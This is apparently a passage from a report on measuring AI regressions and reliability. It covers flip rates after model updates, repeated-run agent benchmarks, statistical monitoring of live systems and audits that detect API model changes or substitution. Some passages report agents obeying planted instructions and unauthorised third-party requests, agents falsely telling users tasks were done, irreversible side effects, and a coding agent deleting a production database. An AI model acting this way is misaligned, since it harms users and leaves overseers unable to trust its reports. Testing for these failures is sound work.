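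Some answers also went from right to wrong when both search methods succeeded. In comparison samples of such questions, this happened to between 1.3% and 7.2%. Those rates come from only 2 to 9 cases per sample, but there were about 6,300 such questions, so the rates imply roughly 80 to 460 broken answers per replacement, compared with only 19 to 33 from broken searches. One likely reason is that a search counted as successful even if it found only one of the two articles a question needed. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage, the share of broken searches rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%.

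Flips in a component are therefore useful for finding the cause of a regression, but a release gate still needs to test the final answers. Blocking every change that breaks a search would stop many harmless changes, and testing only the searches could miss most of the broken answers.

Mixing the old and new search results works much like an ensemble. Taking passages alternately from the two lists cut broken searches on HotpotQA from 143 to 40 for one replacement and raised the net gain in successful searches from 604 to 669. On the set of 3,452 questions, the same method cut broken searches from 97 to 48 but lowered the net gain from 1,177 to 1,024. Keeping all ten results from both methods avoids broken searches, but the language model may have to process twice as much text.

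### Larger models, open-ended work and harm to users

The language models in these experiments have at most about 9 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. It isn't clear how the flip rates carry over to the leading commercial models. A new version that gets 99% of a test right can't have negative flips on more than 1% of it, but people also use stronger models for harder tasks, where mistakes can do more harm. Outsiders can count flips in a commercial model from its answers alone, as long as the company still offers the old version. Computing Sheng and Lu's warning signs requires probabilities and internal data that companies usually don't share.

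Most of the tests have fixed answers, such as a letter, a number or a program that passes its checks, but much of what people ask a chatbot does not. An update that makes a model more flattering or its emails stiffer might produce no flips on these tests.

None of these experiments weighted flips by severity or observed anyone using the updated systems. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if an updated model can't give the right answer, it should repeat the old wrong one, because users may have learned to work around it. They measured how often models do this, but did not test whether it helps users.

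## Experiments on whether more capable agents are more reliable

The experiments on flips used fairly small models and mostly questions with fixed answers. Agents carry out longer tasks with many steps, and researchers measure their reliability by giving them the same task several times. If agents became more reliable simply by becoming more capable, developers could track the average score and expect the worst case to improve with it.

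### τ-bench and the all-attempts score

Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return an order. The agent must follow the company's written policy, and at the end a program checks whether the database contains the right changes. Agents are scored by pass^k, which measures how often they succeed on all k attempts at the same task.

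*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives results for a 32-billion-parameter research model on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model succeeded in 81.6% of attempts, but in all four attempts on only 56.1% of tasks. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would be expected to succeed in all four attempts on 44% of tasks (0.816⁴). The real figure is higher because the failures cluster on certain tasks.

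### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability. The dimensions are borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about more than how often a system succeeds. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
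| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
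| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and reformatted data, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
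| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, in tasks that had any |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe violations. However, the safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. One severe violation in 100 tasks therefore gives the same score as four minor ones, 0.99.

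Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also reworded each instruction five times, simulated tool failures, and asked each agent how confident it was after finishing. They used GPT-4o to check for broken rules.

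### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years of releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

The dimensions improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rates. But on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused large drops for several of them on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to do a completely different search.

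Some of the flat trend may come from the way the researchers measure consistency. A task that an agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always passes. If a new version passes a previously failed task in three runs out of five, the score drops to 0.04, even though the agent has improved. An agent that is learning to do hard tasks can therefore look less reliable for a while.

The test of tool failures was also mild. In the published pseudocode, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, but the test program retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. Most models scored near the maximum on this metric, which is weak evidence that they handle failures well.

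The τ-bench results are also imprecise because there were only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The study gives good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show precisely how far reliability lags behind capability.

### Repeated runs of 2026 models

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their agents made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or updating a car insurance claim. A program checked the company's records for missing, wrong or unwanted changes.

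| Model | Test | One attempt | All attempts | Number of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 507 business tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 507 business tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 507 business tasks | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |
| LOGIGEN-32B | τ²-bench, retail | 81.6% | 56.1% | 4 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because the all-attempts score falls as the number of attempts rises.

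Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks every time and succeeded in about 36% of attempts on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, solving 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time. Retrying these tasks is risky because someone has to undo the failed attempts, which is difficult after a wrong refund.

Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts was between a third and a half of the share they solved at least once. The gap also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its data-analysis tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks than on the "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the "stop" tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either three times or not at all.

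Outcome consistency for the 507 business tasks follows from two published numbers, the average success rate a and the standard deviation s of the success rates across tasks:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × [a(1 − a) − s²]

Li and colleagues report the standard error across tasks, and multiplying it by √507 gives s. For Claude Opus 5, s is 0.0191 × 22.5 = 0.43, so its outcome consistency is 0.85.

| Model | Success rate, one attempt | Outcome consistency |
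| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 0.89 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but GPT-5.4 is much more likely to succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Mistral Large 3 gets the highest consistency because it nearly always fails.

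GPT-6 Astra is newer and more consistent than GPT-5.4 but scores 7 points lower. On car insurance tasks, it scores 46.6%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-5.4. An insurer that switched to the newer model because of its general reputation could have many more failures.

### The case that capability brings reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because current agents are too far from perfect. They accept that it would not for a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

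For an average success rate a, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed lies between a^k and a. It is lowest if every task has the same success rate, and highest if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others. With 20 attempts, the range is 36% to 95% for an average of 95%, 82% to 99% for an average of 99%, and 98% to 99.9% for an average of 99.9%. For Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5%, the range is nearly 0% to 66.5%, so the average is very weak evidence about consistency.

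Capability can therefore make an agent consistent on a benchmark it has almost mastered. But even an agent that averages 99.9% over 1,000 tasks could now fail every time on one task it used to complete.

Some results support the view that more capable agents are more reliable. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, the success rate on the business tasks doubled and consistency rose. Rule violations have also become rarer. On easy tasks, the best agents already give similar results from one attempt to the next.

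### Ordinary tasks with things going wrong around them

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether this reliability survives everyday trouble. They took 618 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps, such as changing a password or sending a payment, and added up to four hazards:

- someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a friend who emails a different password
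- a record that the agent reads contains a planted instruction
- a message asks for a change in an app that has nothing to do with the task
- an app returns an error without showing whether the agent's change went through

The user's request and the correct result stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute the extra failures to the hazards. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% with no hazards to 31.3% with all the hazards.

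| Model | Without hazards | With all hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 39.8% | 25.5% |

More capable agents did better on average when things went wrong, but their success rates also fell further. Lia and Roy Dipta emphasise this larger drop, which averaged 46.7 percentage points for the five best models and 24.5 for the five weakest. However, the best models started with higher success rates and kept about half of their original successes, while the weakest kept about 44%.

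However, capability was a poor guide to how well individual models handled hazards. Five models that scored between 90% and 97% without hazards scored between 27.5% and 72.5% with them. With hazards, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 2 points higher than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which had solved less than half as many tasks without them. A developer who compared models only on their scores without hazards could easily choose the one that handles hazards worst.

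Requests from other people caused the most failures. When these requests were the only hazard, the models failed 42% of the tasks they had solved without hazards, compared with 22% for unclear errors and 10% for planted instructions. The result for errors also casts doubt on the high fault scores in the earlier study, where most faults never reached the agent.

Hazards also made GPT-5.6 Sol less consistent. The gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts and the share it solved every time was 9 percentage points without hazards and 27 with them. Retries didn't make up for the damage, since it solved only 44% of tasks at least once in four attempts with hazards. GPT-6 Astra resisted the hazards best, but it attempted each task only once, so its consistency under them is unknown.

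### Faulty tasks and graders

Low scores can also come from bad tests. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test expected, but the grader marked it as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

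The study also compared results on the full and cleaned task sets. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably, and nearly all the agents became more predictable and safer by its measures. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so faulty tasks don't seem to explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

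On the business tasks, Claude Opus 5's all-attempts score is 19 points below its one-attempt score. Tasks that no agent can pass can't create this gap, because they lower both scores equally. They also can't explain why the all-attempts score is so low. Qwen3.8-27B solved 453 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at most 54 are impossible. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time, so its all-attempts score would be at most 53% (241/453) even without those 54 tasks.

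Ambiguous tasks are harder to rule out, because an agent may pass them only when it guesses what the grader checks for. Anthropic describes a coding task that didn't specify where to save a script, although the grader checked only one location. The simulated customers can also phrase their replies differently from run to run, so some of the inconsistency may not come from the agent.

The tests with hazards require judging what counts as a failure. In most scenarios, Lia and Roy Dipta added an instruction to read the user's texts or emails. An agent might infer from this that the messages matter, including the one from the friend. But the agents also had explicit rules for such cases, so obeying the friend was still a mistake. The damage depends heavily on the test's design, as planted instructions reduced the models' successes by 4% when they arrived by email and by 24% when they arrived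 by text message.

### Time in service, real users and harm

Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which none of these experiments measures. Rabanser and colleagues stopped τ-bench runs after five minutes and GAIA runs after ten, and they left the question of how errors build up over long sessions to future research. A deployed agent may work for days and build on files and notes that contain its own earlier mistakes. Pan and colleagues add that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, a prompt or a tool, so developers have to retest whatever the change affects.

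The customers in these tests are also simulated. Those in the business tasks cooperate, keep the same goal and answer the agent's questions. Real customers change their minds and misremember order numbers, which could make agents less reliable than they were in the tests. They may also notice an agent's mistake and correct it, which could improve the final result. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate can be useful to a programmer who checks its work and unacceptable if it acts alone.

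All-attempts scores also ignore how severe a failure is, but the tests with hazards give some idea of it. The share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20%. Agents were about as likely to follow unauthorised requests involving money or passwords as requests for changes that were easy to reverse. The share of runs in which an agent falsely told the user it had finished the task or taken an action rose from 27% to 61%.

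All of this happened in simulated apps, so nobody lost money or data. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and didn't test the systems involved.

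## What monitoring of live systems shows

The agents in those experiments served simulated customers. Monitoring covers the period after release, when real people use a system and its developers keep changing it. Developers who monitor a system have access to its requests, logs and settings, while customers and independent researchers who monitor it usually see only the answers they get back.

### Monitoring from inside

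The simplest method is to send a fixed set of test prompts to the live system every hour or every day and grade the answers. The prompts stay the same, so a lower score can't come from users asking harder questions. But the score reflects only what the prompts cover, and the test can miss a fault that affects only some of the servers. If a faulty server handles a random 5% of requests, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test prompts will reach it. The test will never detect the fault if the developer's test account always connects to a data centre without it.

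Developers can also grade a sample of real conversations, which hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) recommends doing in the background. Live requests rarely come with correct answers, so a language model often grades the responses. The article recommends calculating a confidence interval for each measure, investigating when its lower end falls below a chosen limit, and adding any new kinds of failure to the release tests.

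A live average can fall even though the system hasn't changed. Suppose it gets 95% of easy requests right and 60% of hard ones. If the share of hard requests rises from 30% to 50%, perhaps because students have come back from holiday, overall accuracy falls from 84.5% to 77.5%. The average can also recover without any fix, because users whose tasks stopped working may leave, which removes their failures from the sample.

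The grader can change too, especially if it is a commercial model that another company updates. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, and the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The measured pass rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. If an update makes the grader stricter, so that it passes only 90% of good answers, the measured rate drops to 83% although the chatbot is as good as before. Developers can detect this by regularly running the grader on a fixed set of old answers that people have already judged. The same set lets them estimate a, the share of good answers the grader passes, and b, the share of bad ones it passes, and correct the result:

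true pass rate = (measured pass rate − b) / (a − b)

In the example, this gives 90% for both versions of the grader.

Privacy limits what developers can sample. A company may have promised its business customers not to read or keep their conversations. If the system fails more often in those conversations than in others, the sample makes it look better than it is. An automatic grader can report totals without anyone reading the text, but then nobody can check its grades or find out what went wrong.

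Ratings and complaints come from people who know what they wanted, but most users never send any. Suppose 10% of answers are bad and users report 1 in 20 of those, so 100,000 answers bring 500 reports. A regression then raises the failure rate from 10% to 30% for a group that makes a tenth of the requests. If this group reports failures as often as everyone else, the total rises to 600, a much larger increase than chance would explain. If it reports only 1 in 200 of its failures, the total starts at 455 and rises to 465, and the developer won't notice. People who don't realise an answer is wrong can't report it, so ratings are a poor way to find convincing mistakes.

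Teams can break down all of these results by slice, but data for small slices accumulates slowly. If a team grades 2,000 conversations a day and 1% are in Portuguese, it grades 20 Portuguese conversations a day. It needs about 200, or ten days' worth, to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with reasonable certainty. The team can detect the fall sooner by grading 200 Portuguese conversations a day and counting each as a tenth of a conversation in the overall average.

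Some monitoring tools don't grade answers. They compare something easy to measure, such as answer length or the share of refusals, with an earlier period. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industry tools have settled on two statistics for this. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the population stability index adds up changes over categories:

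PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If refusals double from 2% to 4% of answers, the population stability index is only 0.014. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so a tool with that limit would not raise an alarm.

### Why repeated checks need their own statistics

False alarms add up over days as they do over slices. If a team runs a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate on an unchanged system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% within 30 days and almost 100% within a year. With a 1% rate, the chance over a year is still 97%.

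Adding each day's results to the earlier ones and testing the total doesn't solve the problem, because each extra check is another chance for random variation to cause an error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and calculated a lower limit for that share from up to 1,000 tosses. They set the usual formula to put the limit above 60% in 10% of runs. It kept to that rate when they checked once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they recalculated the limit as more tosses came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at some point soon passed 10%.

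If a team allows a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole year and divides it evenly among the daily checks, as it might among slices, each check is allowed about 0.014%, so only a large drop will trigger an alarm. This is stricter than necessary, because each day's total shares most of its data with the previous day's.

### Sequential alarms

Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their method has four steps:

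1. Measure the error rate on a sample from before release, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in errors that the team will accept.
3. As the correct answers for live cases arrive, keep updating a lower limit for the live error rate.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit for the live rate exceeds the upper limit from before release plus the tolerance.

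As long as errors haven't risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a value the team chooses. The drawback is that moderate regressions go undetected. In one simulation, the tolerance was 5 points, and a sample of 1,000 cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. With those figures, a system that had a 10% error rate before release would trigger the alarm only when the lower limit on its error rate after release passed 17.5%, so a rise to 17% would almost certainly never trigger it.

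A simplified version of the test works like a bet. Suppose a team knows that 10% of answers used to be wrong and wants to detect a rise to 20%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on every graded answer. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and a right one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. (Bhardwaj's sequential test for release gates uses the same factors.) If the error rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.

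If the error rate has risen to 20%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.0444

per answer. Reaching $20 then takes about ln 20 / 0.0444, or 67 answers. But the gambler steadily loses money while the system is working well. If the doubling comes after 1,000 answers at the old rate, it takes about 830 more answers just to get back to $1.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this, which is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A false alarm will eventually occur, but a team can choose the average time before it does. With an alarm level of $1,000, that average is at least 1,000 answers. The bet also has to suit the size of the rise. At a 12% error rate, the bet above loses money on average, so the last column of the table uses a smaller bet, with factors of 0.12/0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.88/0.9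 for a right one. The table assumes that the team grades 200 answers a day, and its delays are approximate and count from the moment of the change.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Delay if errors rise from 10% to 20% | Delay if errors rise from 10% to 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | At least 5 days | 0.8 days | 16 days |
| $10,000 | At least 50 days | 1.0 days | 22 days |
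| $100,000 | At least 500 days | 1.3 days | 27 days |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer delays detection by about half a day if errors double, and by 11 days if they rise by a fifth. Testing each day's 200 answers separately would also catch a doubling within about a day, but with a 5% false-alarm rate it would give a false alarm every 20 days on average.

Separate alarms for each slice are much slower. If the 200 answers are spread evenly over 20 slices, each slice gets 10 a day. With an alarm level of $100,000 for every slice, false alarms across all slices would still be roughly 500 days apart or more, but detecting a doubling of errors in one slice would take about 26 days.

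Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested their alarm on distorted images. For handwritten digits, they set it to detect a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although this arguably looked like the mildest distortion. When they added three levels of artificial fog to photos, only the thickest consistently triggered it. An alarm for any change in the images could have gone off for the harmless distortions too.

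The method requires correct answers for at least some live cases. A hospital that predicts which patients will return eventually learns which ones did, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't get correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses monitoring without them. A team could also use a language model's grades instead, but a change in the grader could then trigger the alarm.

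### ChatGPT in 2023

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. They access the model through an API (application programming interface), and the provider can change what runs behind the API.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now*, by tercmd, describes how widely people repeated the result that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. *GardenBench*, by Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 version of the study, in which the fall was from 84% to 51%.

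In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes, while one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. Both would score 50% on a list with equal numbers of primes and composites. The original result therefore shows a large change in behaviour but not a loss of mathematical ability.

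The programming test had a similar problem. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues checked only whether the output would run unedited, not whether the program was correct. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, both models did slightly better on visual puzzles, while GPT-3.5 gave helpful replies to more sensitive questions and GPT-4 to fewer.

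Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. A product that runs the model's code directly will fail on the formatting marks around it, even if the code itself is perfect. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that Chen and colleagues advised companies relying on such models to run similar checks on their own applications.

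The study is weaker evidence of unannounced changes. *The Dice Roll Method* cites it as evidence of changes made without a new version name, but the researchers could compare the March and June snapshots because OpenAI offered them separately.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the detection of toxic text through a changing API. They found that model updates could make results worse and affect the choice of prompt. They argue that ordinary software regression tests don't suit such applications, because correctness means something different for a language model, small changes to a prompt can alter its answers, and the same request can get different answers. This single case study can't show how common such regressions are.

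### Detecting that a model has changed

Detecting a change is much cheaper than measuring whether quality has dropped. Some APIs return the model's highest probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment), as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to each model every hour and recorded these log probabilities for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a provider processes requests in batches and on different chips. The researchers therefore compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods:

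S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. They flagged 37 changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Most of the changes were probably real, because the threshold for flagging them was strict, but the providers the researchers contacted did not confirm them. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint, the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because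 the provider had made a superficial change in how it converted tokens into text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. This is useful because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied for most likely. With random word choice turned off, a model normally begins its reply to the same prompt with the same token. On a border input, it switches between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie so that only one token appears. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints.

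The researchers collected 50 replies to each of up to five border inputs per endpoint, then three more per input each day. When two first tokens are equally likely, three replies will all begin with the same one 25% of the time, so one prompt on one day is poor evidence of a change. They counted a change only if the average difference from the first 50 replies stayed small for at least four days and then large for at least four. Over 23 days, they found 8 such changes on 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model had been redirected to a different model. The four-day rule would miss any fault that a provider fixed within three days.

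Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In laboratory tests on small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.87 even when the change was a single training step on one example, a difference few users would notice. Because it is so sensitive, an alert doesn't show whether a change is harmful, harmless or an improvement. The method is most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive quality test.

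### Independent daily trackers

Trackers that measure quality have to grade whole answers. Jacob Phillips's DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Marginlab, which isn't affiliated with any model developer, runs Anthropic's Claude Code daily on tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a programming benchmark. The tracker aims to detect statistically significant drops in performance, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the margins within which a difference could be due to chance. The tracker will flag a real drop exactly as large as the margin only about half the time. The last column shows how large a drop has to be for an 80% chance of detection, assuming the normal score is known exactly.

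| Results | Margin, in points | Drop with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (one day) | ±13.8 | 20 |
| 350 (one week) | ±4.8 | 7 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.3 | 3 |

A 5-point regression would therefore be nearly invisible from one day to the next and could easily escape notice for a week.

The tracker may be more sensitive than these margins suggest. The margin for 50 results is calculated as if every task were equally uncertain. Suppose that Claude Code always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and solves the other 15 half the time. Its average is 55%, and the usual formula gives a margin of ±13.8 points. But only the 15 uncertain tasks can vary from day to day, so the real margin is ±7.6 points. This extra sensitivity applies only to this selection of tasks and doesn't help detect regressions on other kinds of work.

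GardenBench runs just over 100 everyday tests on models from seven companies once a day, and a full run costs less than $50. From 17 to 31 August 2026, the three best models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) often swapped places. Closely matched models would do this even if nobody changed them, because a model with an 80% chance of passing each of 105 tests will typically see its score vary by about 4 points from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, however, regard such daily variation as meaningful.

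During a trial from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes to the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues say only that the changes may explain the decline. Nine days of results are too few to rule out chance, particularly when a tracker follows many models and any of them could score poorly for a week.

Code Canary relies on programmers' ratings instead of fixed tasks. Users spend about ten seconds rating the quality of the code and the number of corrections it needed (Benenson, 2026, *Introducing: Code Canary*). They share the tool, programming language and type of task, but no code or prompts, which avoids most of the privacy problem. The ratings cover real work and can be compared across tools, languages and types of task. But the raters are volunteers, and a wave of complaints online could lower their ratings of a tool that hasn't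 changed.

Pass rates miss some losses of quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed 296 proposed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and they would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. A coding agent could therefore start writing code that maintainers like less while its tracker score stayed the same. Faulty tasks also hide regressions, because a task that no agent can pass will never show a drop. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes large parts of popular agent benchmarks as broken in subtle ways.

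### When a system changed, how much, and why

Hourly measurements of log probabilities can date a sudden change to within about a day, while a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day can usually date a moderate regression only to a particular week or month. Either method can show that a change came before an announcement, or that complaints began when there had been no measurable change.

When a tracker reports a drop, the size of the drop describes performance on the tracker's own tasks. Estimating how many users a regression affected requires a random sample of live traffic, which only the provider has. Outsiders can count the endpoints that changed, but the number of customers per endpoint may range from ten to ten million.

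The cause is harder to establish, because different changes can have the same effect on the answers. New weights, a new system prompt and a new type of chip can all shift log probabilities. The text comparison in *You've Changed* (2025) responds both to a different model and to instructions an attacker has inserted into the prompt. Marginlab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so a drop could come from the model or the harness. When Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code in 2026, it found three faults in the harness and none in the models, as Willison (2026) notes.

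Some outside audits test for one particular cause, a provider secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from the reference model's. That alone doesn't prove substitution, because honest providers also alter the distribution, for example through default system prompts or limits on repeated words (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Such settings tend to shift all the answers somewhat, while replacing the model for a fraction of requests adds individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* uses this difference to distinguish substitution from ordinary changes in settings.

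Two other audits look for features that ordinary settings rarely affect. *AgentProv* compares which tools a model chooses in fixed situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its tests. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and costs about $0.67 per audit, even for GPT-6 Astra. In tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, which matters when an alarm amounts to accusing a provider of fraud.

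A provider can also change a model but keep its name without intending to deceive. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this drift as a separate problem from substitution, because the provider still considers it the same model. Even a perfect test for substitution wouldn't identify which setting had changed.

Developers have more evidence than outsiders about why quality fell. If live quality falls while scores on fixed prompts stay level, the users' requests or the grader may have changed, or the prompts may miss the affected tasks. If both fall, a change to the system is the likelier cause, and the team can check its log for what it altered around that time. But it may have changed the model, the system prompt and the serving software in the same week. To separate their effects, it has to reverse the changes one at a time and rerun the same prompts,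 which outsiders usually can't do.

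## Incidents in which average measures missed a regression

Developers sometimes publish reports that trace a loss of quality to particular changes. OpenAI published one on GPT-4o in May 2025, and Anthropic published one on its Claude models in September 2025 and another on Claude Code in April 2026. Both companies test changes before release, but in all three cases they began looking for the cause only after users complained.

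### GPT-4o, April 2025

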